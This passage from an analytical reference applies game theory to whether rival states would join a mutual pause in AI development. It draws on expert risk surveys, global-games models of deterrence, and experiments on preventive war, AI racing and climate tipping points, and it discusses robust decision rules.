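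Actors' choices about other hazards are a poor guide to the AI risk they will accept, because the stakes were different. Britain's nuclear limit, for example, is a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per person per year. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey from May and June 2026, the median expert gave a 10% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100, if AI progress is rapid. Spread evenly over the years, that is at least a 1 in 7,000 chance of death per person per year, which is above the nuclear limit. Yet Britain might not stop developing AI even if it believed the forecast, because it could fear that a rival would develop AI first and dominate the country, whereas a regulator who refuses a reactor licence has no such worry.

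According to the same survey report, the US government made a more relevant choice on 12 June 2026, when it suspended all foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models. This shows that the government will restrict an AI system at some commercial cost. But it used an export-control directive and left American users with access, so it may have worried about who had the models rather than what the models might do.

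An actor's spending on precaution shows the minimum value it places on avoiding a loss. A state that spends $1 billion to cut the chance of a catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points must value avoiding it at $1 trillion or more. If the state thinks the same money buys a cut of only 0.01 points, the minimum is $10 trillion, so the reviewer needs to know how large a cut the state expected. Spending on development is harder to interpret. Roussel and colleagues mention that critics of a moratorium point to the Chinese company Alibaba, which announced a roadmap to superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. A company would make that investment if it were indifferent to the danger, but also if it were worried and expected its competitors to continue.

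Individuals' risk thresholds are no easier to estimate. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, saying that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone. His colleague Evan Hubinger, whose job is to make Anthropic's systems safe, put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at over 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Someone in that job could find the danger intolerable but stay because they think leaving would make it worse.

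### Behaviour in exercises

A reviewer can choose the circumstances of an exercise, but not those of a historical case. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of one of RAND's Day After AGI exercises, in which participants recommend a course of action to the US president. In the scenario, the participants first learned from intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party had decided on a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company asked for government support, claiming that it had crossed a performance threshold that represents AGI.

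Participants who thought falling behind China was a bigger threat than the danger to humanity wanted to hinder China's progress or speed up America's. Those who stressed safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage for an understanding with China. Participants also disagreed about whether the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage. Those who thought it would favoured a more aggressive response, even though it would have meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. These two disagreements correspond to *C* and *W* in the model of Roussel and colleagues. Participants had all read the same scenario but recommended different responses because they assigned different values to *C* and *W*.

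This is good evidence about which judgements drive a recommendation, but weaker evidence about any government's threshold, because the participants did not have to live with the result. The scenario also began with China already racing, so it tested whether Americans would hold back while a rival went ahead, which requires a much higher *C* than joining a mutual pause. To study a mutual pause, a reviewer should run another version in which participants receive intelligence reports that China has stopped, and vary the stated probability of catastrophe between runs to find where the recommendation changes.

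When Americans play the Chinese side as well, the results mostly reflect what Americans believe about China, and observers tend to assume that others see a danger as they do. One check is to have each analyst write down their own threshold before estimating the rival's. If the analysts who fear AI most also think that Beijing fears it most, they are probably projecting their own views onto Beijing.

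### What surveys of experts can add

The best-known figures come from AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. It asks how likely future AI advances are to cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe human disempowerment. In 2023 the median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, with answers ranging from 0% to 100%, according to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026).

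Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article, reports the results of the next round, which AI Impacts conducted in December 2024 and published in September 2026. The median rose to 10% and the mean to 18.3%. Across three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. Only about a tenth of invited researchers replied, and the sample probably underrepresents those at the leading companies, who publish less than they used to.

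Risk estimates depend heavily on who is asked and how the question is worded. The audience at a public event at Harvard gave a mean estimate of 50.5%, which *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) attributes partly to who chose to attend. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticises the way AI Impacts frames its question. Portfolio mentions a separate survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when asked an open question. Someone can think a catastrophe has a 10% chance and still worry more about something else from day to day.

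Lists of famous people's estimates are even less reliable. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists an estimate of 10–20% from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, while *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists his estimate as about 50%. *The AI Risk Spectrum* also notes that many such estimates have no timeframe, and that some are for extinction while others are for a permanent loss of power.

These surveys measure beliefs about danger, and only indirectly how much danger people would accept. The Forecasting Research Institute asked about the chance, by 2050, of an AI accident or attack that kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage. The general public put it at 35%, and the median expert at 62%. Yet in polls that Roussel and colleagues cite, 64% of Americans wanted superintelligence held back until it is demonstrably safe, while only 34% of researchers in the AI Impacts survey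 were most optimistic about a slower pace of development. The questions differed, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that people who see less danger may still be less willing to accept it.

Policy designers can learn more from what experts expect governments to do. In the same Forecasting Research Institute survey, the median expert gave a 50% chance that, by 2030, the United States, Britain or the EU would restrict an AI system's initial public release on safety grounds. Restricting one release is a much smaller step than pausing development, so a government-imposed pause must be less likely.

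### Write down a range

Suppose the evidence suggests that B puts the danger of racing between 5% and 15%, and that its *C* is between 1 and 6. If every combination of values in those ranges is equally likely, there is only about a 55% chance that B is willing to join a mutual pause. A reviewer who reported only the midpoints, 10% and 3.5, would conclude that B is willing and miss this uncertainty.

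The ranges for the United States and China should be wider than that. American public statements are consistent with an estimate of the danger near zero, or with a higher estimate that the president has reasons to play down. China's are consistent with a government that would not pause at all, or with one that would pause on equal terms. People within a government also have different thresholds, and a four-year election cycle can replace those who make the decisions, so the range should be wider for a policy that has to last ten years than for one that has to last ten months.

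### Which mistake costs more

With a *C* of 4, if A pauses because it wrongly thinks B is willing to pause too, it ends up about 0.13 worse off than if it had also raced. A could also wrongly think B is unwilling, and race when B would have paused. If two willing states both make this mistake about each other, each ends up with −0.18 instead of 0.50, which is about 0.68 worse.

| *C* for both states | Loss from pausing while the rival races | Loss to each when two willing states both race |
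|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.38 |
| 4 | 0.13 | 0.68 |
| 6 | 0.08 | 0.98 |

The second mistake is also harder to notice. A state that pauses while its rival races soon discovers its mistake, but when two states that are willing to pause race instead, each sees the other racing and concludes that it was right.

A should still pause only if it is at least 31% sure that B will too, because it has to weigh the size of each loss against its likelihood. Recovering the 0.68 requires both states to correct their estimates. If A realises that B is willing and pauses, but B still thinks that A is unwilling, B races and A falls from −0.18 to −0.31. The comparison also assumes that a state that pauses still has some chance of winning. An adviser who thinks that falling behind would be permanent and ruinous will put the loss from pausing while B races much higher.

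### Why thresholds are unlikely to converge

Some of the disagreement about AI risk is about information and could shrink, but a designer who waits for the science to settle may still face the rest. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts are highly skilled in machine learning but have had little exposure to the central ideas of AI safety. *The Economics of p(doom)*, however, describes two camps, one that sees AI as a controllable tool and one that sees it as an uncontrollable agent. People who start from such different views can interpret the same incident differently.

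In the AI Impacts surveys, the median estimate of the risk of catastrophe doubled between 2023 and 2024, but in 2024 researchers were still split almost evenly on pace: 34% were most optimistic about faster development, 29% about the current speed and 34% about slower development. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a newer survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. Opinion may have changed, or the newer survey may have used a different sample and question, but a large minority still did not favour slowing or stopping.

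Experts who share a fear can also want opposite policies. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Kreps argues that the main danger is a long period in which nobody knows how close rivals are to AGI, so a faster and more open race might be safer. Brundage argues that speed itself is the danger because it leads developers to cut corners. More evidence that the race is dangerous would not settle this disagreement.

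Governments have less technical knowledge than these experts and more at stake in who wins. Even if Washington and Beijing both believed that racing carried a 10% danger, a government with a *C* of 2 would still race against a paused rival, while one with a *C* of 4 would not.

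## Predict what actors do when each is unsure of the other

A government with a *C* of 4 would join a mutual pause, but it may still race because it and its rival must each choose before knowing what the other will do. To predict their choices, a reviewer has to work out how sure each government must be that the other will pause, and then whether either has grounds to be that sure.

### How sure a state has to be

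In Roussel and colleagues' model, a state with a *C* of 4 needs to be 31% sure that an equally capable rival will pause. The table shows how the confidence needed changes with *C*. In each row, it equals the loss divided by the sum of the gain and the loss.

| *C* | Gain from pausing if the rival pauses | Loss from pausing if the rival races | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.050 | 0.188 | 79% |
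| 3 | 0.173 | 0.160 | 48% |
| 4 | 0.296 | 0.133 | 31% |
| 6 | 0.541 | 0.078 | 13% |

For any *C* between 1.6 and 8.9, the confidence needed is (0.2426 − 0.0274*C*)/(0.0476 + 0.0953*C*). (This formula, the cutoffs below and the invented payoffs for weapons are this reference's own calculations and illustrations.)

Two states, A and B, each with a *C* of 3, would each get 0.50 from a mutual pause and −0.03 from a mutual race. If each thinks there is a 45% chance that the other will pause, both race. A can't tell whether 45% is a sensible estimate without knowing B's *C* and what B thinks A will do.

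### When each state knows only its own *C*

Suppose each state knows its own *C* and thinks the other's is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 6. Each state pauses if its *C* is above some cutoff and races if it is below. If both use a cutoff of 2.74, each expects the other to pause with probability 54%, because 54% of the range lies above the cutoff. A state with a *C* of 2.74 needs exactly that probability to be willing to pause. States with a higher *C* need less, so they pause, while those with a lower *C* race. Neither state gains by changing its cutoff, so this is an equilibrium.

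Racing by everyone is also an equilibrium. If no state ever pauses, even a state with a *C* of 6 will race, because it needs to be at least 13% confident that the other will pause before it does so itself. If each state initially gives the other more than about a 25% chance of pausing, and both keep adjusting to each other, they settle at the cutoff of 2.74. If they start below 25%, they end up racing.

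There is a 54% chance that both states have a *C* above 1.6, which makes them willing to join a mutual pause. In the better equilibrium, the chance that both pause is 30%. The other 24% is the chance that both are willing but at least one races because it is not sure enough that the other will pause. In the worse equilibrium, they never both pause.

Now let the range run from 0 to 10. A state with a *C* above 8.9 pauses whatever its rival does, and each state knows there is an 11% chance that its rival is such a state. That chance is high enough for a state with a *C* above 6.2 to pause too, which makes the rival still more likely to pause.

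| Step | States that pause | Chance that the rival pauses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | *C* above 8.9 | 11% |
| 2 | *C* above 6.2 | 38% |
| 3 | *C* above 3.5 | 65% |
| 4 | *C* above 2.4 | 76% |
| Limit | *C* above 2.0 | 80% |

The only equilibrium cutoff is about 2.0, and everyone racing is no longer an equilibrium. Neither state needs a *C* above 8.9 to pause. Two states with a *C* of 3 both pause, because each thinks the other might pause regardless of what its rival does, or might suspect that its rival will.

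The wider range also raises the average *C* from 3 to 5, so it helps to return to a range of 0 to 6 and change only the extremes. If there is slightly more than a 13% chance that the rival would pause regardless, universal racing is no longer an equilibrium and the cutoff falls to about 2.3.

A small chance that the rival will race whatever its *C* has the opposite effect. Suppose that chance is 10%. If every other state with a *C* above 1.6 paused, a state would need a *C* of 2.3 to find pausing worthwhile. But if only states with a *C* above 2.3 pause, the cutoff rises to 2.7, then 2.9, then 3.1, and keeps climbing until nobody pauses. Two states with a *C* of 5 then race each other, although each would have paused if it had thought the other was just over 20% likely to pause.

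A reviewer who writes down only a best estimate of the rival's *C* therefore leaves out the chance that the rival would pause alone and the chance that it would race against a paused opponent, both of which can determine the outcome.

### Small errors about a shared danger

So far the two states have valued a catastrophe differently. Uncertainty can also defeat a pause when both have the same *C* but each measures it with a small private error. This is a global game, which *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* (van Damme and Carlsson, 1993) defines as a game whose payoffs come from a random draw that each player observes imperfectly.

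Suppose each state's estimate is within 0.1 of the true *C*. A state with an estimate above 9 is certain that *C* exceeds 8.9, so it pauses. A state with an estimate just below 9 thinks there is almost an even chance that its rival's estimate is above 9. At that *C*, even a small chance that the rival will pause is enough, so it pauses too. The same argument then applies to successively lower estimates. Meanwhile, a state with an estimate below 1.5 races. A state with a slightly higher estimate races too because it fears its rival will, and this argument applies to successively higher estimates.

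The two chains of reasoning meet at the estimate where a state thinks its rival is equally likely to pause or race, and is itself indifferent between the two. The cutoff is therefore a *C* of about 2.9, where the confidence needed is 50%.

| True *C* | If both know it exactly | If each has a small private error |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1.6 | Both race | Both race |
| 1.6 to 2.9 | Both pause, or both race | Both race |
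| 2.9 to 8.9 | Both pause, or both race | Both pause |
| Above 8.9 | Both pause | Both pause |

(Close to 2.9, the errors can put the two states on opposite sides of the cutoff.)

van Damme and Carlsson proved the general result for games with two players and two choices. As the errors shrink towards zero, this process of elimination leaves only the risk-dominant choice, which lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare describe as roughly the best response to an opponent who is equally likely to do either thing. In the opening example, A had to be more than 60% sure of B, so carrying on was risk-dominant even though both states preferred a mutual pause.

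When *C* is 2.5, two states get 0.50 each from pausing together and 0.05 each from racing. Their errors are so small that each knows a mutual pause would be better, and knows that the other knows. They race anyway because they are no longer certain at some later step in the chain of "A knows that B knows that A knows".

The result requires some possibility, however remote, that *C* is extreme enough to settle a state's choice by itself. The private errors must also matter more than what both states know in common. If both rely mainly on the same published risk assessment, a mutual pause and a mutual race can both be equilibria again. With more players or more choices, the prediction can depend on how the errors are distributed. Still, *Global Games with Strategic Substitutes* describes the experimental support for the prediction as strong, citing work by Heinemann and colleagues and by Elbittar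 and colleagues.

Some kinds of uncertainty may help. Roussel and colleagues conjecture that a moratorium would be stable in more cases if states were less sure who was ahead.

### Weapons that deter and weapons that frighten

Chassang and Padro i Miquel (2008), in *Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk*, apply global games to the question of whether weapons keep the peace. In their model, two groups choose between peace and attack in each period. Peace brings both a steady benefit, and it ends when either attacks. The outcome depends on four payoffs:

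- *V*: living in lasting peace
- *F*: attacking a neighbour that is peaceful
- *W*: attacking at the same time as the neighbour
- *S*: suffering a surprise attack

*F* is always greater than *W*, and *W* is greater than *S*, so striking first is an advantage. A group's predatory motive is *F* − *V*, what it gains by attacking a peaceful neighbour. Its preemptive motive is *W* − *S*, what it gains by attacking a neighbour that is about to attack.

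If both groups know the benefits of peace exactly, peace can last whenever *V* is at least *F*. The harm from being attacked is irrelevant, because in a peaceful equilibrium neither group expects an attack. Adding weapons to both sides makes war more destructive, which lowers *F* and so always makes peace easier to sustain.

If each group has its own slightly inaccurate estimate of those benefits, peace lasts only when *V* is greater than *F* + (*W* − *S*). The fear of being attacked then matters, no matter how accurate the estimates become. More weapons still lower *F*, but they may lower *S* by more.

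| Weapons on both sides | *F* | *W* | *S* | *V* needed with exact knowledge | *V* needed with small errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 7 | 3 | 1 | 7 | 9 |
| Intermediate | 6 | 2 | −3 | 6 | 11 |
| Extremely destructive | −20 | −21 | −22 | −20 | −19 |

If lasting peace is worth 10, it survives small errors in the first and third rows but not in the second. Chassang and Padro i Miquel suggest that this is why nuclear weapons helped to prevent direct fighting in the Cold War while semi-automatic rifles have contributed to civil wars in Africa. In their model, the most dangerous weapons do much more damage to the side struck first than to the side that strikes. A technology that would let whichever state finished first disable its rival's programme is closer to the second row than the third.

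Their condition determines whether peace can survive but doesn't guarantee that it will. Nobody in the model wants to stay peaceful while under attack, so mutual attack is always an equilibrium as well. The model has no equivalent of the state with a *C* above 8.9, whose existence ruled out universal racing.

Unequal strength can help keep the peace when each group's information contains small errors, although with exact knowledge it only makes peace harder, because it raises the stronger group's *F*. With small errors, peace survives if the two groups' losses from attacking a peaceful neighbour, multiplied together, exceed their gains from attacking an aggressive one, multiplied together. Two equal groups with the intermediate weapons each lose 4 by attacking a peaceful neighbour and gain 5 by attacking an aggressive one. Peace fails because 4 × 4 is less than 5 × 5. Now suppose that one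 group is so strong that striking first hardly changes how a war would end. The strong group might lose 1.5 by attacking a peaceful neighbour and the weak group 9, while each gains only 1 by attacking an aggressive one. Peace survives because 1.5 × 9 is greater than 1 × 1. The weak group still needs enough weapons to make conquest unattractive, because the strong group would attack if its *F* rose above 10.

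The same reasoning applies to outside help that arrives late. When each side knows the other's situation exactly, the promise of a delayed peacekeeping mission makes war more likely, because it shortens the punishment for starting one. When their knowledge contains small errors, the promise can prevent war by reducing the harm of being attacked first, which weakens the motive to strike preemptively. Chassang and Padro i Miquel find that this works best when the victim of a first strike keeps falling further behind. If victims can retaliate effectively, only early help improves the chances of peace. A race in which an early lead compounds resembles the case where the victim keeps falling behind, so promising to help any state that pauses while others continue could make a pause more likely, even if the help would come late.

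### When fear spreads and when it deters

Chassang and Padro i Miquel assume that it is always best to meet an attack with an attack. Baliga and Sjöström ask when a dispute has this structure. In their model, two players each hold part of a territory, and either can challenge the other by claiming more. If only one challenges, it claims the most its opponent would give up rather than fight, so the opponent concedes. If both challenge, neither can back down and they fight. Each player privately knows how much it would lose by challenging, in troops, sanctions and reputation, minus any benefit at home from looking tough.

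A few players lose so little by challenging that they always do it, and a few lose so much that they never do. In a coordination game, players who are almost willing to challenge do so because they might be facing someone who always challenges. Fear of their challenges then leads slightly more reluctant players to challenge too, as in the calculation above, where a 10% chance of an unconditional racer ended all pausing. The players who never challenge set off a similar chain toward restraint. In chicken, fear of a challenge encourages restraint, so a state may prefer to leave its rival unsure whether it would give way.

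Which game the players are in depends on two features of the dispute:

| | Small first-mover advantage | Large first-mover advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Low cost of conflict** | Fear deters | Fear spreads |
| **High cost of conflict** | Fear deters | Fear deters |

Fear spreads in the top right corner because a large first-mover advantage hurts a player who holds back against a challenger more than it helps a player who challenges alone. The amount of land is the same in both cases, but it matters more to a player who has little left. Baliga and Sjöström place nuclear weapons in the bottom left because these weapons are very destructive and give the first striker little advantage if the victim can strike back.

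For two equal players, Baliga and Sjöström also find the point at which raising the cost of conflict stops making challenges more tempting. If the whole territory is worth 1 and moving first raises a player's chance of winning from 50% to 60%, a higher cost makes conflict more likely until the cost reaches 0.4, and less likely after that. At 0.4 the opponent is already willing to give up the whole territory, so a higher cost cannot gain the challenger any more.

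The bottom row may not apply to a technology race, because it assumes that a player who doesn't challenge never ends up in a conflict. Baliga and Sjöström note that if surprise attacks started wars automatically, severe harm from war and a large first-mover advantage could make fear spread. A state that pauses is similarly exposed to any catastrophe its rival might cause, so the prospect of a worse catastrophe need not turn the race into a game of chicken.

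The model also covers investments made before a dispute. Ronald Reagan's missile defence programme would have made the United States less afraid of war, and so more likely to challenge the Soviet Union. It would also have made the United States less willing to concede, so the Soviets would have gained less by challenging. In a game of chicken, both effects push the Soviets to back down, which tempts each side to spend too much on defences. Building settlements on disputed land can invite a challenge, even though it looks just as tough, because a government that could lose the settlements in a war will give up more land to avoid one.

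As a weak power grows stronger, it becomes more aggressive and the established power becomes less so. If the established power started out much stronger, the risk of war rises at first, then falls once the rising power is strong enough that the established power gives way. The worry that a rising power will lead to war is often called the Thucydides Trap, after the historian's explanation of why Sparta went to war with Athens.

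### An experiment on preventive war

A declining power may want to fight while it can still win. Abbink, Dong and Huang tested this in *Preventive Wars* (2022) with 470 students at Nanjing Audit University. In each of two stages, a rising player divided 10 tokens between itself and a declining player, who could accept the offer or fight. A fight cost each player 5 tokens, cancelled any earlier offer and gave the winner all 20 tokens from both stages. The declining player had an 80% chance of winning in the first stage but only 30% in the second.

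Fighting at once was therefore worth 20 × 0.8 − 5 = 11 tokens to the declining player. The rising player could offer at most 10 in the first stage. It could promise more for the second stage, but by then the declining player would be too weak to enforce the promise. According to game theory, the declining player always fights, which leaves the rising player with an expected −1 tokens. A binding promise of 11 tokens would have left the rising player with 9.

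Abbink and colleagues then varied the rules. In most versions, they matched players with new partners in each of 20 rounds.

| Version | Game theory predicts | Declining players who fought in the first stage |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | War | 57% |
| Declining player's first-stage chance of winning cut to 70% | Peace | 41% |
| Rising player bound by its second-stage promise | Peace | 44% |
| Two minutes of free chat before each round | War | 29% |
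| Same partner and role throughout | War | 37% |
| Fighting costs 9 tokens | Peace | 27% |
| Fighting costs 1 token | War | 72% |

Changes that were predicted to make war less attractive did reduce it. But the predicted rates of war were either 100% or 0%, and the lowest observed rate was 27%. Chat and repeated play were predicted to make no difference, but chat cut the number of wars almost in half.

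Pairs seem to have used the chat to agree on an equal split, either 10 tokens and then nothing, or 5 and then 5. When the first offer was 5 tokens, declining players fought 66% of the time in the baseline and 31% of the time with chat. Chat did not work by making promises credible. Players in every version without binding promises could announce what they planned to offer in the second stage, and these announcements had no detectable effect, even with chat.

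Binding promises helped less than they should have, partly because rising players offered less than the necessary 11 tokens in 42% of cases. Even when they offered enough, 32% of declining players fought. Rising players earned no more on average than in the baseline, while declining players earned 11.8 tokens instead of 10.2.

When fighting cost 9 tokens, a first offer of 7 should have been enough to keep the peace. Declining players held out for 10, even though this cost them money. Rising players learned to offer 10, after which only 8% of declining players fought, and war had almost disappeared by the later rounds. A reviewer who calculates the smallest concession a rival should accept may therefore set it too low, because the rival may also care about fairness.

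The experiment isolates the problem of unenforceable promises. Everyone knew the payoffs, and only the declining player could start a fight, so fear of a surprise attack could not cause one. The closest parallel in the technology race is a leader asked to pause while its rival catches up.

### Where equilibrium predictions fail

Equilibrium models assume that players weigh the danger against the prize. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested this more directly in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. Pairs of participants repeatedly chose between Safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and brought a larger immediate payoff. Each Unsafe choice increased a player's own risk of a setback if that player won or tied. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. A race lasted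 at least five rounds, and each extra round had a 20% chance of being the last.

Raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% made no significant difference to how often people chose Unsafe, and neither did their attitudes to risk, which the researchers measured separately. The opponent's last move mattered most. In the baseline case of the fullest statistical model, when the opponent chose Unsafe, the odds that a person would choose Unsafe in the next round were about 1.8 times as high. People who began with Unsafe also tended to choose it later.

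The title's claim about falling behind has weaker support. Being ahead reduced Unsafe choices after both players had chosen Safe, but the effect was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. Fernández Domingos and Han had not planned these analyses before collecting the data. The setback also harmed only the player who took the risk, so the experiment cannot show how people would respond to a shared catastrophe.

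Even so, the result gives reason to doubt the cutoffs above, which predict a state's choice from its *C* and its beliefs about the rival. If governments behave like these participants, a reviewer could predict a rival's behavior better from its reaction to the last visible move than from its risk threshold. The opening moves would also matter more than they do in the models. Governments may be less reactive than the participants because they have advisers and months to deliberate, but they also answer to a public that can see when a rival moves ahead.

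Another weakness is that most of these models include exactly two players. *First Attack, Final Offensive* (Dam, 2026) studies an actor that has found one potential enemy and can't rule out others. In one example, the enemy is certain to keep attacking. If nobody else is involved, the actor can expect to survive 2.63 periods out of three by striking, compared with 1.91 by doing nothing. Striking is sure to remain better, whatever the actor believes about the others, only if the chance that one of them intervenes is at most 44.5%. Over 200 later periods, that limit falls to 3.9%. Above the limit, whether striking is better depends on what the unseen actors would do.

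For a pause, the unseen actor might be a third country or a company with a secret programme. Suppose the payoffs stay the same, but a pause works only if all three rivals join, and each decides independently. A state with a *C* of 4 still needs to be 31% sure that all of them will pause, so it must be about 68% sure of each.

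## Test the policy against wrong assumptions

In Roussel and colleagues' model, a state with a *C* of 4 should pause if it is at least 31% sure that its rival will too. That figure depends on several estimates, some of which will be wrong. To find out which errors matter, a reviewer lists every assumption, varies each across its plausible range, and records where the recommended action changes. The aim is a robust policy, one that still performs acceptably when its assumptions about other actors are wrong.

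### List the assumptions and vary them

Suppose A has a *C* of 4 and thinks there is a 50% chance that B will pause, so A plans to pause. The table changes one assumption at a time, using the model's published formulas.

| Assumption | Starting value | Range tried | A races instead if the value is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that B pauses | 50% | 20% to 70% | Below 31% |
| A's own *C* | 4 | 2 to 6 | Below 2.9 |
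| Chance that a win by racing ends in catastrophe | 15% | 5% to 20% | Below 12% |
| Chance that a racing state beats a pausing one | 82% | 68% to 95% | Above 91% |
| Payoff from losing safely | 0 | 0 to 0.3 | Never in this range |
| A's chance of winning if both do the same | 50% | 27% to 73% | Never in this range |

(The third row holds the speed gained by racing fixed.)

A reviewer with limited time should investigate the first four rows, where A switches somewhere within the plausible range. The fifth row can wait. The sixth is borderline, because a state with only a 27% chance of winning needs to be 49% sure of B.

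Changing one assumption at a time can miss errors that matter only in combination. If the danger is 13% instead of 15%, A needs to be 42% sure of B, and if its *C* is 3.5 instead of 4, it needs to be 39% sure. Neither error alone changes the decision, but if A makes both, it needs to be 51% sure, and pausing becomes the wrong choice. RAND's *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* describes how analysts can find such combinations by running a model on hundreds or thousands of sets of assumptions to see how each plan performs. Lempert's *Robust Decision Making (RDM)* (2019) describes the same method as a stress test that identifies the scenarios most relevant to a policy.

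Some assumptions are built into the model's structure, so varying its numbers doesn't test them. Roussel and colleagues list several of their own: there are only two states, each chooses once, each can only pause or race, and the contest ends when one of them builds superintelligence. They expect that more players would make a moratorium harder to sustain. The assumption that the first superintelligence ends the contest can matter more than any number in the table. In Gan's simulations, a 24-month mutual pause removes most of the danger only if the first country to finish also ends the danger from the other's programme.

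The list of possibilities may also leave out the true one. *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (2026) discusses earlier work by Manski, Sanstad and DeCanio, who compared climate policies by assuming that one of six prominent climate models was correct, though there was no good reason to believe that any of them was. The paper proposes adding a "residual state" that stands for everything the analyst has left out. For A, this might include B announcing a pause while continuing in secret.

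### Choose a criterion and defend it

After getting the results, a reviewer needs a rule for comparing policies that do well under different assumptions. The common rules give different answers when applied to the payoff table for a *C* of 4.

| Rule | Score for pausing | Score for racing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value, if B is 50% likely to pause | 0.10 | 0.01 | Pause |
| Expected value, if B is 20% likely to pause | −0.15 | −0.10 | Race |
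| Worst case | −0.31 | −0.18 | Race |
| Largest regret (lower is better) | 0.13 | 0.30 | Pause |

The worst-case rule, or maximin, picks the action whose worst result is least bad. Minimax regret picks the action whose largest regret is smallest, where regret is how far an action's result falls short of the best the actor could have achieved in the same circumstances. If B pauses, A's regret from racing is 0.30, and if B races, A's regret from pausing is 0.13. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) warns that people sometimes confuse the two rules, which lead to the same choice only in special cases.

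The worst case for A is always that B races, so the rule gives no weight to outcomes in which B pauses. Under this rule, A races whenever *C* is below 8.9, even if A is 99% sure that B will pause. If both states follow it, both race, and each state, by being cautious, does what the other feared. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022) describes a similar weakness in infrastructure planning, where a single disaster scenario can determine the choice. The rule is easier to defend when the actor's own choice can prevent the disaster.

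Planners often prefer minimax regret, sometimes called Least Worst Regret, because it needs no probabilities. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) applies it to climate policy. The study identifies the best policy for each of several model structures, tests every policy in every structure, and selects the policy with the smallest maximum regret across 100 combinations. It finds that allowing for model error favours faster emissions cuts.

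However, with two actions and two possible responses, minimax regret gives the same answer as assuming that B is equally likely to pause or race. In the pause example, it therefore favours pausing whenever *C* is above 2.9, the same cutoff that small private errors produced. The cutoff stays at 2.9 even if A has good evidence that B is only 10% likely to pause.

Regret also depends on which options are considered. Suppose A's advisers add a defensive programme that would give A 0.05 if B races and −0.20 if B pauses. A's largest regret from pausing rises to 0.36, because A could have got 0.05 against a racing B. Its largest regret from racing is still 0.30, and its largest from the new programme is 0.70. Adding the programme therefore changes the rule's recommendation from pausing to racing, even though the programme itself ranks last.

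Other rules can also disagree. McPhail, Maier and colleagues note in *Robustness Metrics* that different measures of robustness can rank the same options differently. A reviewer should therefore choose the rule, and write down why, before seeing which policy it favours. If there is any evidence about B, expected value is usually the easiest rule to defend, provided the reviewer reports the 31% at which the choice changes. Minimax regret is a reasonable cross-check when there is almost no evidence.

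### When nobody knows where the tipping point is

The table above treats the danger of racing as a single number. With many hazards, people know that too much of an activity would be catastrophic but don't know where the tipping point is. The economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg studied this problem with laboratory games about climate change. In the first study, *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), groups cooperated to avoid a catastrophe even when they were unsure how large the loss would be, but cooperation collapsed when they were unsure where the tipping point was.

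In a second study, *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) tested how much uncertainty is too much for collective action. They put 500 students at the University of Magdeburg into groups of ten and gave each student €11 to spend on poker chips, which represented cuts in emissions. A student's first ten chips cost €0.10 each and the next ten cost €1 each. Every chip bought paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group bought fewer chips than the tipping point required, every member lost €15. Each student also had a separate €20, so nobody could lose their own money. The students announced a nonbinding group target and a nonbinding personal pledge, then chose once how many chips to buy.

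In one version, everyone knew the tipping point was 150 chips. In the other four, a computer drew the tipping point at random from a range centred on 150 after the students had chosen.

Suppose the range is 140 to 160 and the others have bought their share of 160 chips. A student's last chip costs €1 and pays them back €0.05, so its net cost is €0.95. It lowers the chance of catastrophe by 5 percentage points, which is worth €0.75, so a self-interested student does not buy it. If the range is 145 to 155, the same chip lowers the chance by 10 percentage points, which is worth €1.50, so the student buys it. The last chip is worth buying if the range is no wider than the loss divided by the chip's net cost, here €15/€0.95, or about 15.8 chips.

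Below this dividing line, the students are in a coordination game, where buying enough chips and buying none are both stable. Above it, they are in a prisoner's dilemma. The formula also suggests why uncertainty about the size of the loss does little harm. If the loss is equally likely to be €10 or €20, its average is still €15, so the dividing line does not move for someone who cares only about averages.

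| Tipping point | Prediction | Groups certain to avoid catastrophe | Students who bought at least as many chips as they pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | Success | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | Success | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | Failure | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | Failure | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | Failure | 0 of 10 | 18% |

In the second row, the other six groups each had at least a 30% chance of avoiding catastrophe. In the last row, the best group lowered the chance of catastrophe by only 7%. Each version had only ten groups, but the differences between the first two rows and the last three are large and statistically significant. The results fit a dividing line anywhere between 10 and 20 chips, so they do not confirm the exact figure of 15.8.

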